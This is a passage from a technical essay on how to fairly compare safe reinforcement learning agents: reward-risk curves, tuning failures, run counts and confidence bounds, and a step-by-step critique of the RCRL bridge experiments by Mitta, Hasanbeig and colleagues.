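Choosing a uniform set of weights also means assuming that users who care only about reward are as common as users who care only about safety, which is odd for a safety benchmark. An evaluator could instead pick a winner by averaging over the weights that real users might hold, or stop after the Pareto step and publish the remaining agents with their unscaled figures.

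### Tracing a curve of reward against risk

Many agents have a setting that controls how cautious they are, such as a cost limit, a penalty or the threshold of an action filter. A comparison at one setting each may reveal only that one designer chose a bolder setting than the other. Suppose that each of two methods runs at three settings, with the following rewards:

| Survival | Method behind the bold agent | Method behind the cautious agent |
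|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 72 |
| 90% | 76 | 71 |
| 98% | 72 | 69.6 |

At equal survival, the bold agent's method gets more reward in every row. An operator who requires 98 per cent survival should use that method with a more cautious setting, although they would have chosen the other agent if they had compared the two only at their designers' settings.

SMBPO has such a setting in its penalty C. With C = 0 it becomes MBPO, the ordinary algorithm that Thomas and colleagues built it on, so raising C from 0 would take the algorithm from ignoring violations to avoiding them. They also plot return against the number of violations so far instead of training steps, so a reader who can accept 50 violations can look up the return each algorithm had reached by its fiftieth. They report that SMBPO reaches rewards comparable to those of several model-free safe-RL algorithms, with far fewer violations.

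More risk does not always bring more reward, because an agent that fails early loses the rest of its run. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested this with an "exploding bandit". The agent has ten arms and up to 25 pulls. Each arm has a known set of features, and its average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. Every reward includes random noise, and the bandit explodes if any reward exceeds a threshold set near the average reward of a typical best arm. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate cases where something a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

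A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated probability of exploding exceeds a limit, and the episode ends if it blocks every arm. One version averages this probability over all the theories the agent considers possible. Another uses the highest probability given by any theory that is still plausible, and a separate setting controls how many theories count as plausible. A third uses the true probability, which is unavailable to real guardrails, and serves as a reference.

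Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the pessimistic guardrail blocked almost everything when it considered many theories, so deaths and rewards were both low. When it considered few, it seldom blocked anything and deaths were frequent. Rewards rose with risk until the loosest limit, 10 per cent per pull, where they began to fall because so many episodes ended early. Even the cheating guardrail had a high death rate at that limit. As Bengio and colleagues point out, an agent that takes a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 pulls dies in about 93 per cent of episodes.

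A simplified calculation gives the same shape. Suppose the threshold is 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent always has an arm whose risk equals the limit.

| Limit per pull | Average reward per pull | Expected pulls | Expected total reward | Survival over 25 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.00 | 2.0 | 10 | almost 0% |
| 10% | 3.72 | 9.3 | 35 | 7% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 22.2 | 59 | 78% |
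| 0.1% | 1.91 | 24.7 | 47 | 98% |

The limits of 50 and 10 per cent are worse than 1 per cent on both reward and survival, which leaves a choice between the last two rows. An evaluator who looks only at total reward would pick the 1 per cent limit, and about 22 of every 100 bandits would explode. Total reward counts early death only through the income lost afterwards, not as a harm in itself.

Curves need more runs than single points do, and they help only if the methods' settings produce overlapping survival rates. If one method survives at most 70 per cent of runs and another survives at least 90 per cent, the evaluator cannot compare them at the same level of survival. An agent without a caution setting gives one point, which the evaluator can still compare with another method's curve at that point's survival rate.

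### Safe in training and unsafe afterwards

An agent that survives training because it never went near anything dangerous may not have learned what to avoid. Suppose a Q-learning agent on the twelve-square grid finds the top route early and follows it for 1,000 episodes without a failure. The evaluator then starts it on the middle square in column 2, which it has never visited. All four of its table entries for that square are still 0, so it chooses at random and has a one in four chance of moving down onto the fatal square first.

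Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, found a large gap between methods for learning which states are unsafe. Their method, ReQueST, uses a learned model of the environment to generate possible behaviour, including some it expects to be dangerous, and asks a user to label it. An agent then uses what the method has learned to act in a version of the environment with different starting positions. In a navigation task with simulated users, ReQueST identified every unsafe state and its agent never entered one. The competing methods identified none, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

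A likely reason is that an agent pursuing reward in the training environment comes across few of the worst states, so the user has little chance to label them. ReQueST can show the user a crash without causing one, but it relies on a model of the environment that Reddy and colleagues trained on random behaviour. On a real machine, that behaviour could cause the failures the method is meant to avoid. They suggest that safe demonstrations by an expert could be used instead, but did not test this.

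Training and evaluation results can also differ when the environment stays the same. Ramanujam and colleagues flagged any algorithm whose average reward or violation changed by more than 100 in absolute terms and by more than 30 per cent between the last round of training and the evaluation. At least one algorithm was flagged in each of several tasks, including the compressor, generator and inventory tasks.

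The evaluator should therefore stop learning at the end of each surviving run, test the final policy from starting positions it has not seen, and report how many of the original runs survived both training and testing. If the cautious agent's policies failed in 75 per cent of these tests, only about 25 of its 100 runs would survive both. If the bold agent had explored more widely and its policies failed in only 10 per cent, 54 of its 100 runs would survive both, despite 40 failures during training.

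## Tuning the agents and making enough runs

Survival rates such as the bold agent's 60 per cent are treated as exact and apply to an agent whose settings have already been chosen. In practice, designers choose settings by trial and error, and evaluators estimate rates from a limited number of runs. Either step can change which agent appears safest.

### Failures before the scored run

A hyperparameter is a setting the designer fixes before training, such as the step size α or the exploration rate ε in Q-learning. Designers usually train the agent many times with different values and keep those that work best. This search breaks a rule against failures during training, because every trial is also a training run in which the agent can fail.

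Suppose a designer tries 50 settings, makes 5 runs with each, and sees an average of 2 failures per run. The search causes

50 × 5 × 2 = 500 failures

The designer submits the safest setting, and the published score is zero failures, although the agent survived partly because the designer had learned from 500 earlier failures which settings to avoid. Even if the trials are one-life runs, which can each fail only once, the search could destroy 250 robots.

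The same problem can affect a Bayesian agent. If a designer picks the prior Beta(1, 99) for the wet square because it did best in trial runs there, the agent starts with information from those runs, including any slides that happened during them. Those slides belong in the table of starting knowledge.

A search also makes the chosen setting look safer than it is. Suppose all 50 settings are equally good and each survives 60 per cent of one-life runs. A setting survives all five of its trials with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8 per cent, so about four of the 50 will have perfect records by luck. The designer will choose one of these and may expect it never to fail, but it will fail in 40 per cent of later runs. The scored runs therefore need seeds that were not used in the search.

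### How published comparisons tune their agents

Researchers often tune their own algorithm more than its competitors. Wagner and colleagues ran the competing algorithms with the default settings of a standard software library, except that they lowered the cost limit to 0. Their own algorithm had one new setting without a default, so they searched for a good value between 0.6 and 0.9. This probably gave it only a small advantage, because they used the same value, 0.75, on every task, and the competitors usually did worse than the whole range of trade-offs found in the search. But the defaults may not suit a cost limit of 0, and Wagner and colleagues did not search for better ones.

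*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) properly tuned the competing algorithms on every task. It tested each with three learning rates and then with several cost budgets, looking for the fewest violations that still allowed reasonable behaviour, and it lists every combination it tried. It found that a very low cost budget can reduce performance without making the agent any safer. A designer could hardly have guessed this without trial runs, and the search measured the violations in those runs.

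These searches can be large. *Saute RL* (2022), which introduced the method behind PPOSauté, varied four settings for each of two algorithms. A full search would cover 81 combinations for TRPO-Lagrangian and 108 for the new method. Some of the final values, such as a penalty learning rate of 0.03, are not in the listed search ranges, so there may have been further trials. With the chosen settings, the new method also trained for 20 million steps and TRPO-Lagrangian for only 4 million.

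Engineers who tune real machines have more reason to count violations. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) tuned the controller of a motor-driven axis and counted the trials that broke a constraint. In simulation, its method had a median of one violation per 50-trial search. SafeOpt, an algorithm designed to search safely, had more violations when its own settings were tuned, because it deliberately tests points near the edge of the safe region. Keeping those settings fixed reduced the violations but slowed the search.

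An agent can also adjust its settings during the scored run, so any failures this causes count towards its score. *Meta SAC-Lag* (2024) does this for its safety settings and reports fewer violations than competing methods, with similar or higher returns. This reduces the need for an earlier search but doesn't remove it, because the designer still has to choose how the adjustment works.

### Tuning on one per cent of a lifetime

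Another way to restrict tuning is to limit how long each trial may last. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* for agents that are supposed to keep learning for as long as they operate. The designer may test each setting for only k per cent of the full run's steps. The designer then fixes the best setting, and the agent starts again and completes the full run.

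They tested this rule on DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. In one task the agent catches falling balls, and two entries of its observation swap every 10,000 steps. In the other it balances a pole on a cart, and the task never changes. Each full run lasted 10 million steps, so with k = 1 each trial lasted 100,000 steps. On both tasks, the tuned agents did well early on and then collapsed, whichever of three methods was used to pick the best setting. Since this also happened in the unchanging task, a changing environment can't be the whole explanation.

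SAC had similar trouble with a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk for the first half of training and then run. When SAC was tuned on a short period of walking, the robot walked better at first than with the default settings. Performance then dropped, and SAC learned almost nothing about running.

Short trials favoured settings that give good results quickly. In the ball task, the learning rate chosen with k = 1 was ten times the rate chosen from full-length trials. In the pole task, short trials led to an exploration rate of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for full-length trials. Performance improved as k increased. Several techniques that help a network keep learning also reduced the collapse, although none was best on every task. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, consistently worked well on the pole task but failed in a larger grid world.

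A later version, *Position* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2025), criticises the usual practice on Atari video games, where designers test each setting for 200 million frames and then report results over the same 200 million frames. The criticism is stronger when failures are forbidden, because a designer with one robot cannot use a full lifetime of it to test settings.

The rule does not limit the number of failures, however. In the earlier example of a 100,000-step reset run, agent A had about 20 failures, all in its first 500 steps, while agent B had about 100, spread evenly over the run. A one per cent trial lasts 1,000 steps, which is long enough to include all of A's failures but only about one of B's. If A and B were two settings of the same agent, the designer would choose B, which is worse over the full run, and the short trial would not have prevented any of A's failures.

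The rule also does not limit how many settings a designer may try. Mesbahi and colleagues list ranges for DQN on the ball task that allow 960 combinations, and they made ten runs per setting. If they ran every combination, the search took 960 million steps, or 96 full lifetimes. They say the rule is meant to encourage better agents, not to provide a tuning method. An evaluator who wants to limit harm should cap the total number of failures during tuning.

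Such a cap is also fairer than allowing every agent the same number of values per setting. A tabular agent with three settings and three values of each needs 27 trials to cover every combination. DQN has more than 14 settings, so the same coverage would take over 4 million trials.

### One exploration setting reverses a ranking

*CRAX*, published in June 2026, shows how much a single setting can matter. It varied the entropy coefficient, which rewards an agent for choosing actions more randomly, so a higher value means more exploration. The task was the easiest version of Point Push, in which a simple robot pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. The table gives the reward after 300 million steps, averaged over three seeds, with the cost per episode in brackets.

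| Algorithm | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 0.005 (default) | Coefficient 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.7 (24.6) | 25.3 (24.6) | 70.1 (25.0) |
| PPO-PID | 4.0 (21.1) | 31.4 (25.2) | 69.7 (24.9) |
| P3O | 9.8 (24.6) | 34.0 (25.3) | 74.5 (25.7) |
| FOCOPS | 53.5 (26.4) | 50.3 (24.2) | 29.3 (24.8) |

Without the exploration bonus, FOCOPS earns more than five times as much reward as any other algorithm, but with the bonus at 0.02 it earns less than half as much as each of the other three. Costs stay near the limit of 25 almost throughout, so the other three did not gain reward by incurring much more cost.

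Small differences in cost still matter if the evaluator counts any cost of 25 or more as unsafe. P3O then ranks first at 0, with a reward of just 9.8, because FOCOPS is over the limit. FOCOPS ranks first at 0.005, and PPO-PID ranks first at 0.02.

The main comparison in *CRAX* used the default of 0.005, and FOCOPS won this task with a reward of 64.3, compared with 26.6 for PPO-Lagrangian. The defaults came from software whose developers had tuned them for walking robots without safety limits. The three algorithms other than FOCOPS also share a setting called the clip, which restricts how far one update can change the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised their rewards to between 81 and 82. FOCOPS has no clip, but changing one of its own settings raised its reward from 52.8 to 71.2 in longer runs. With better settings for every algorithm, FOCOPS would probably fall behind, though by less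 than the clip results alone suggest.

Three seeds are not many for this task. With the default settings, PPO-PID averaged 31.4 in this sweep, 20.8 in a longer one with three seeds, and 17.2 in the main comparison with ten. The rise from 4 to 70 is much larger than that variation, so the effect is very likely real. But the order of the three leading algorithms at 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

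The sweep gives costs only at the end of training, so it doesn't show whether more exploration caused more violations along the way. On this task, the sweep of shared settings covered 42 combinations with three runs each, or 126 runs of 150,000 episodes. At a cost of 25 per episode, the whole search would collect about 470 million units of cost. This is harmless in a simulator, but a one-life test could not allow any violations.

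### How CPO lost its lead

An older case shows how hard it can be to explain a reversal afterwards. Joshua Achiam and three co-authors introduced CPO in 2017 and found that it kept to its cost limit more reliably than a Lagrangian method. Two years later, Ray and colleagues found the opposite in Safety Gym, where CPO exceeded the limit on nearly every task. Achiam was also a joint first author of the second paper, so the reversal did not come from rivals misunderstanding the algorithm.

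At least three things had changed. The tasks were different, and Ray and colleagues inferred that the new ones were harder and made errors in CPO's approximations matter more. They had tuned each class of algorithm by hand until it performed reasonably, and warned readers not to treat the results as the best each could achieve. They also left out the learned failure predictor that the 2017 version used to adjust the cost signal.

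Some evidence supports the explanation based on harder tasks. CPO's excess cost was 35 per cent of unpenalised PPO's on tasks with the simplest robot but 107 per cent with the four-legged robot, the hardest, so there CPO was no safer than an algorithm that ignores cost. On the circle task that Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker used in 2024, which resembles one from the 2017 paper, CPO again had a much lower cost rate than TRPO-Lagrangian. But both later studies used only three seeds, and neither isolated the effect of the missing predictor. Running CPO with and without the predictor, on both old and new tasks and with equal tuning, would show how much each change contributed.

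Until someone does that, the claim that CPO is less safe than Lagrangian methods applies only to one version of CPO, tuned by hand, on one set of tasks.

### What no failures in ten runs can show

Failures in a good agent are rare, so a small number of runs gives very little information about them. If an agent fails in a share p of runs, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a perfect record at least 5 per cent of the time is the 95 per cent upper bound:

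p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Evaluators in this field commonly use three runs, but an agent that completes all three without a failure could still fail in more than half of its runs. For more than about 30 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. To show that an agent fails in fewer than one run in a thousand, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

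Comparing two agents is harder. Suppose one fails in 1 per cent of runs and the other in 5 per cent. The chance that both get through ten runs without a failure is

0.99¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.54

More than half the time, then, a ten-run comparison would show two perfect records, even though one agent is five times as dangerous. A standard approximation gives the number of runs each agent needs:

n ≈ 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

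The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of declaring a difference between equal agents and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the power of the test).

| True failure rates | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 17 |
| 5% and 20% | 73 |
| 1% and 5% | 282 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

These figures are slightly optimistic. A more cautious test needs about 330 runs per agent to separate 1 per cent from 5.

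Running more episodes within one run cannot replace doing more runs. An agent that completes 10,000 episodes safely may have found a safe route early, and the same agent with a different seed might fail in its third episode. Extra episodes do help when testing a policy that no longer changes, but the results then apply only to that policy.

The number of seeds needed also depends on what the evaluator measures. *CRAX* trained each algorithm with 20 seeds on eight tasks and calculated how uncertainty in the average reward and cost changed with the number of seeds. The 95 per cent confidence interval was about plus or minus 90 per cent of the average with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five, after which it shrank slowly. *CRAX* therefore used ten seeds for most results. That is reasonable for averages, but ten runs without a failure still leave an upper bound of 26 per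 cent on the failure rate. A narrow interval from three runs doesn't show that three were enough, because the runs may agree by chance. This happened on two tasks, including Point Push, where the interval was narrower with the first three seeds than with all 20.

### Giving both agents the same worlds

An evaluator can get more from each run by testing all the agents in the same set of worlds. Suppose two agents each make one run in each of 100 worlds, and A fails in 4 while B fails in 10. If they had faced separate sets of worlds, a difference this large would arise by chance about 10 per cent of the time between equally safe agents. But suppose the worlds were shared, and B failed in all four worlds where A failed and in six others. The two agents then had different results in only six worlds, and A did better in every one. For equally safe agents, a split of six to nothing in either direction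 has a probability of

2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 3 per cent

The evidence for A is stronger because some worlds were hard for both agents, and that shared difficulty no longer adds noise to the comparison. If the agents had never failed in the same world, testing both on the same set of worlds would not have helped.

Two agents tested with the same random seed can still face different worlds, because programs usually draw all their random numbers from one sequence. If one agent uses an extra number to choose an action, every later random event in its world changes. The evaluator should generate the layouts and random events separately from the agents' choices, for instance by deciding in advance whether the first, second and third crossings of a wet square will cause a slide.

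Running both agents in the same worlds helps compare them but doesn't make either agent's own failure rate more certain. If the set happens to contain mostly easy worlds, both agents will look safer than they are.

### Can anyone afford enough runs?

In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous benchmarks in reinforcement learning often require more resources than researchers have. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic small tasks, enough to treat the results as the truth. They then imitated ordinary studies by drawing small samples from these results, 1,000 times for each sample size, and checked how often the studies' confidence intervals were wrong.

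The studies used the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. With fewer than about 100 runs per algorithm and task, its 95 per cent confidence intervals could miss the true value more than 5 per cent of the time. Even with 100 runs, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly ran from 0 to 1, too wide to separate similar algorithms. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs unless one was clearly best on every task, yet well-known papers often use only one, three or five.

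These experiments measured reward, but the rate of rare failures is no easier to estimate. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should make weaker claims about rankings and run more controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. Of the 144 experimental papers they surveyed from a major 2022 conference, 131 included benchmarks and only 51 included scientific testing.

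On the wet square, such a test needs far fewer runs than counting failures does. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, Thompson sampling survived about 95 per cent of runs there and the greedy agent survived all of them. Detecting that difference by counting failures takes about 150 runs per agent. But the difference arises only because Thompson sampling sometimes crosses the square, which it does at least once in about 85 per cent of runs, so three runs would almost always include a crossing. The evaluator could even make the square harmless during the test, as long as the agents do not know. The test would show which agent takes the risk, but not how often the risk leads to a failure in other environments.

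Faster simulators weaken the argument that enough runs would take too much computing time. In *CRAX*, a 500-million-step PPO run on the robot-arm task takes about 13 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. At that speed, 282 runs of each of two agents would take about five days. One-life runs would often be quicker, because they stop at the first failure. Five days for one task, without tuning, is still a lot for most researchers, but it is possible. That many runs would not be possible on physical robots, where each failure may destroy a machine.

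### A plan for a small budget

Suppose an evaluator can afford 400 simulated one-life runs to compare two agents. A sensible division is:

| Purpose | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| Tuning: 10 settings with 3 runs each | 30 |
| Scored runs in 150 shared worlds | 150 |
| Scored runs with the second-best setting | 20 |

The evaluator should write down the following rules before the first run:

1. Each agent gets the same number of tuning runs and the same limit on failures. Here, no agent can fail more than 30 times in tuning.
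2. The evaluator chooses settings by reward and by how often the agent attempts something risky, because three runs say almost nothing about a failure rate.
3. Each agent keeps one setting for all scored runs, which use worlds that played no part in tuning.
4. The report gives the tuning failures next to the scored failures and lists every setting tried.
5. The number of scored runs is fixed. An evaluator who stops as soon as one agent is ahead will find false differences too often.

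If an agent survives all 150 scored runs, its failure rate is probably below 2 per cent. The plan can reliably distinguish a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of about 7.5 per cent, but not from one of 5 per cent. If the agents' ranking reverses when both use their second-best settings, the evaluator should report that the ranking may depend on tuning. With only 20 runs, the evaluator will be able to detect only a large change.

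With 20 runs on physical robots, the evaluator should do all the tuning in simulation and give each agent ten scored runs. Ten runs per agent are enough to reliably distinguish only agents whose rates are as far apart as 10 and 80 per cent. If the rates are closer, the evaluator should publish the individual runs as examples of what can happen, along with the upper bound for each agent, and not name a winner.

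## Checking a published comparison step by step

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, by Rohan Mitta, Hosein Hasanbeig and four co-authors, is a good test case for the evaluator's questions because its main environment is small and it reports failures during training. It appeared in December 2023 and at a conference in 2024, and it extends a 2022 workshop paper, *Risk-Aware Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Cautious Exploration*. Other methods have appeared since, so this section uses the paper to show how to check a comparison, not to represent the state of the art.

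### How the algorithm removes risky actions

The agent starts in one corner of a grid of 20 × 20 squares and has to cross a narrow bridge, past unsafe squares, to reach a goal. It can move in four directions or stay where it is. Each action works as intended 96 per cent of the time, and each of the four other results has a 1 per cent chance. The goal gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. An episode ends at the goal, on an unsafe square or after 400 steps. The shortest crossing takes 22 steps. The agent can see which squares within two steps are unsafe.

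The algorithm, Risk-aware Cautious RL (RCRL), combines Q-learning with a Bayesian model that decides which actions Q-learning may use. At each step it works as follows:

1. From the Dirichlet counts, it estimates the chance that each action leads to an unsafe square within two steps, assuming that the agent then takes whichever action it believes is safest.
2. It calculates the variance V of that estimate, which is larger when the agent has less experience.
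3. It adds a margin for uncertainty: Φ = estimated risk + √( V × C / (1 − C) ).
4. It removes every action whose Φ is above a chosen limit, Φmax.
5. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, favouring those with high Q-values. If no action remains, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, however high that risk is. Mitta and colleagues call this "safety mode".

C is the confidence the agent requires before it accepts an action. If the estimated risk is 1 per cent and its standard deviation is also 1 per cent, Φ is 4 per cent when C is 0.9 and 2 per cent when C is 0.5. C falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so Φ approaches the estimated risk. Because C depends on visits to the state, the margin above the estimate also shrinks for actions the agent has never tried there.

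### Three priors and their results

Mitta and colleagues tested three priors. Each gives a count of 1 to every unintended result of an action. The intended result gets a count of 1 in Prior 1, 12 in Prior 2 and 96 in Prior 3. The agent therefore starts by expecting each unintended result 20 per cent of the time under Prior 1, 6.25 per cent under Prior 2 and 1 per cent under Prior 3. Only Prior 3's figure is correct. The only outside baseline was Q-learning with a penalty for entering unsafe squares. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the time-outs and failure rates calculated from the published counts.

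| Agent | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures | Time-outs | Failures per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1 | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 41.5 | 10.8 |
| Prior 1 | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 576.1 | 27.9 |
| Prior 2 | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 43.6 | 6.4 |
| Prior 2 | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 114.9 | 0.1 |
| Prior 3 | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 78.2 | 2.9 |
| Prior 3 | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 77.6 | 0.2 |
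| Q-learning with penalty | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 94.9 | 66.0 |

With Prior 1 and a limit of 0.01, the agent crossed fewer than 30 times in its first 500 episodes, which is why its runs were longer. It had no information about where its actions led, so near an unsafe square every action looked too risky, and it went into safety mode and picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action looked slightly safer than the others, and the agent chose it on every later visit. In one run the action was "stay", and the agent remained on the same square until it slipped off. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an agent with a filter like Karimpanal and colleagues' stayed near its starting point and earned no reward.

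The stranger result is that Prior 3, the accurate one, led to 14.4 failures at the limit of 0.01, while Prior 2 led to 0.5. Suppose the agent is two squares from an unsafe square and considers moving one square closer. Under Prior 3 the move works with probability 0.96, and from there the agent has a 1 per cent chance of slipping into danger even if it tries to retreat. The estimated risk is

0.96 × 0.01 = 0.96 per cent

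which is just within the limit. Under Prior 2 it is 0.75 × 0.0625, or 4.7 per cent. So once its margin has shrunk, the agent with Prior 3 accepts the closer path, and it correctly judges the risk to be within what it may take. The agent with Prior 2 would need about 60 safe retreats from the closer square before it accepted that path, and it hardly ever goes there to make them.

Mitta and colleagues' maps of visited squares fit this explanation. The agent with Prior 3 regularly used a square next to an unsafe one, whereas the agent with Prior 2 went one square further before turning. If each step next to an unsafe square carries a 1 per cent chance of slipping into it, 14.4 failures correspond to about 1,440 such steps, or three per episode.

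### Failure rule, attainability and starting knowledge

The comparison clearly defines failure as entering an unsafe square. Because these are reset runs, the results apply to one-life runs only up to each run's first failure. Not counting a time-out as a failure is reasonable, but a time-out exposes the agent to slips for 400 steps instead of about 22.

Since any action can slip, no agent can guarantee a safe step next to an unsafe square. Still, over its ten runs, the agent with Prior 2 and the limit of 0.01 crossed 3,846 times and failed five times, or about one failure per 770 crossings, which suggests that nearly safe crossings are possible. Most of the failures with Prior 3 were therefore avoidable. Given the map and slip rates, an evaluator could calculate the exact minimum risk of a crossing. The paper gives only the shortest possible crossing, so a reader can compare the agents'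 speed with the ideal but not their safety.

On starting knowledge, the comparison with Q-learning is very uneven. RCRL sees unsafe squares before touching them, and Q-learning does not. RCRL's priors also include the fact that a move can only lead to a neighbouring square. Prior 3 adds much more. Starting from Prior 1, an agent would have to observe 95 moves without a slip for each state-action pair to reach the same counts. With 400 squares and five actions, that is

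400 × 5 × 95 = 190,000 moves

A designer who knows that the floor is equally slippery everywhere could specify Prior 3 from far fewer observations. The agent cannot, because it keeps separate counts for each state-action pair and, like tabular Q-learning, does not generalize from one pair to another.

The fairest match for Q-learning is Prior 1 with the limit of 0.33, since that agent does not know where its actions lead. It failed in 10.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 66 per cent for Q-learning. Much of this large improvement could come from the agent's view of nearby hazards. The comparison for Priors 2 and 3 omits an obvious competitor, a Q-learning agent with the same view and a fixed rule never to aim at an unsafe square it can see. It would fail only by slipping and would not need to estimate risk.

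### One bridge and one slip rate

Except for a Pacman game, all the tests use the same bridge and the same slip rate. Two of the priors overestimate the chance of slipping and the third is correct, so no test covers an agent that underestimates the danger. If the true slip rate were 20 per cent instead of 4, moving closer to an unsafe square would carry a risk of 0.8 × 0.05, or 4 per cent, but the agent with Prior 3 would still initially estimate it at 0.96 per cent.

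Mitta and colleagues repeated the bridge test with four diagonal moves added, for a total of nine actions. With this small change, the advantage of Prior 2 almost disappeared.

| Nine actions, limit 0.01, 500 episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Prior 2 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| Prior 3 | 391.7 | 15.4 |

The agent with Prior 2 now fails about as often as the agent with Prior 3 and hardly ever crosses. Mitta and colleagues suggest that the low limit may explain why it crosses so rarely. If the counts are the same as before, Prior 3 is no longer exact, because its expected chance of a particular slip is 1/104, or 0.96 per cent, when the true chance is 0.5 per cent.

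### What the risk limit promises

The paper reports how many failures each agent had but not when they happened. For Prior 3 with the limit of 0.01, the rate is 14.4 / 500, or 2.9 per cent per episode. If episodes were independent, the chance of a run without a failure would be

0.9712⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 2 million

The failures probably came mostly in the early episodes, before the agent had settled on a route, but that would not help in a one-life run. An uneven spread of failures between runs could help. If one run had all 144 failures, the other nine had none. For Prior 2, the average of 0.5 means five failures in total, so at least five of its ten runs had none. A list of the failures in each agent's ten runs would have shown how many runs were free of failures.

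A reader might take a limit of 0.01 to mean that the agent fails in at most 1 per cent of episodes, and conclude from the 2.9 per cent that the algorithm broke its promise. But the limit applies to each action and looks only two steps ahead. An agent that took a 1 per cent risk on each of the 22 steps of the shortest crossing would fail in

1 − 0.99²² ≈ 20 per cent

of episodes without ever exceeding the limit. Over 400 steps, the figure is 98 per cent. So 2.9 per cent is well within what the limit allows. For a 95 per cent chance of surviving 500 crossings of 22 steps each, the average risk per step would have to be about 1 in 200,000, and a single step next to an unsafe square carries a risk of 1 in 100.

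The limit also applies to what the agent believes, and no longer holds in safety mode. With Prior 1, the agent failed in 28 per cent of episodes under a limit of 0.01 and in 11 per cent under the looser limit of 0.33. The stricter limit made that agent less safe, or at least kept it failing for longer, because it prevented the agent from learning how to cross.

### Reward, tuning and runs

Reward is simple to judge here because the return is 1 for a crossing and 0 otherwise. Among the agents with five actions and 500 episodes, Prior 3 had more crossings and fewer failures with a limit of 0.0033 than with a limit of 0.01. With the lower limit, it also had 37 more crossings than Prior 2 with a limit of 0.01, and 0.6 more failures. Prior 2 is therefore preferable only if one failure outweighs more than about 60 crossings, and that threshold is uncertain because it depends on counts of only 11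 and 5 failures over ten runs. Prior 3, the accurate prior, looks dangerous only when both agents have to use the same limit. The paper's learning-speed curves need more care because they count the steps in successful episodes and leave out the failures.

Mitta and colleagues say they set the limits of 0.33 for Prior 1 and 0.0033 for Prior 3 after the first results. By then, the ten runs with Prior 1 had failed about 4,180 times and those with Prior 3 144 times. On a real machine, those failures would have to be counted as part of tuning. The paper reports Q-learning with only one setting. It doesn't give the penalty's size or the rule by which C falls with each visit, although the code is public.

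Ten runs are enough to show that RCRL fails far less often than Q-learning on this bridge. They are probably enough to separate Priors 2 and 3 with five actions, unless a few runs account for most of the 144 failures. The Pacman results come from a single run each. With a two-step view of risk the agent failed 77 times in 311 episodes, and with a three-step view 68 times in 275. Both failure rates are about 25 per cent because each run stopped when the success rate passed 75 per cent. The only real difference is that the three-step run reached that point 36 episodes sooner.

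### What later work changed

Hasanbeig later worked on a method without a learned model, described in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024). Omi and colleagues object that an agent with a learned model "tends to agree with itself", especially early in training. The agent that kept choosing "stay" is a good example. In their method, designers write the safety rules by hand and relax them in stages. On a grid with lava, for instance, the first rule forbids lava altogether, and a later one permits it once the agent has collected wood and taken it to a workbench. Over ten runs, this produced fewer violations than using the final rule from the start. Omi and colleagues cite the earlier study but did not test RCRL, so their results do not show which approach is safer.

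In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) kept the learned model and filled several gaps in the earlier comparison. Their agent knows which transitions are possible, estimates their probabilities and periodically rebuilds an action filter from the estimates. They ran each configuration 100 times, plotted violations throughout training, and included an "oracle" filter that uses the true probabilities. The oracle shows how much of an agent's failure rate comes from not knowing the environment. They did not test RCRL either.

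Their results confirm that looking only a few steps ahead is a weakness. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip into danger, and each road takes 100 steps. When the filter looked between 6 and 75 steps ahead, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1 per cent of episodes. When it looked 100 or more steps ahead, the policy was never unsafe. By comparison, RCRL looked only two steps ahead on the bridge.

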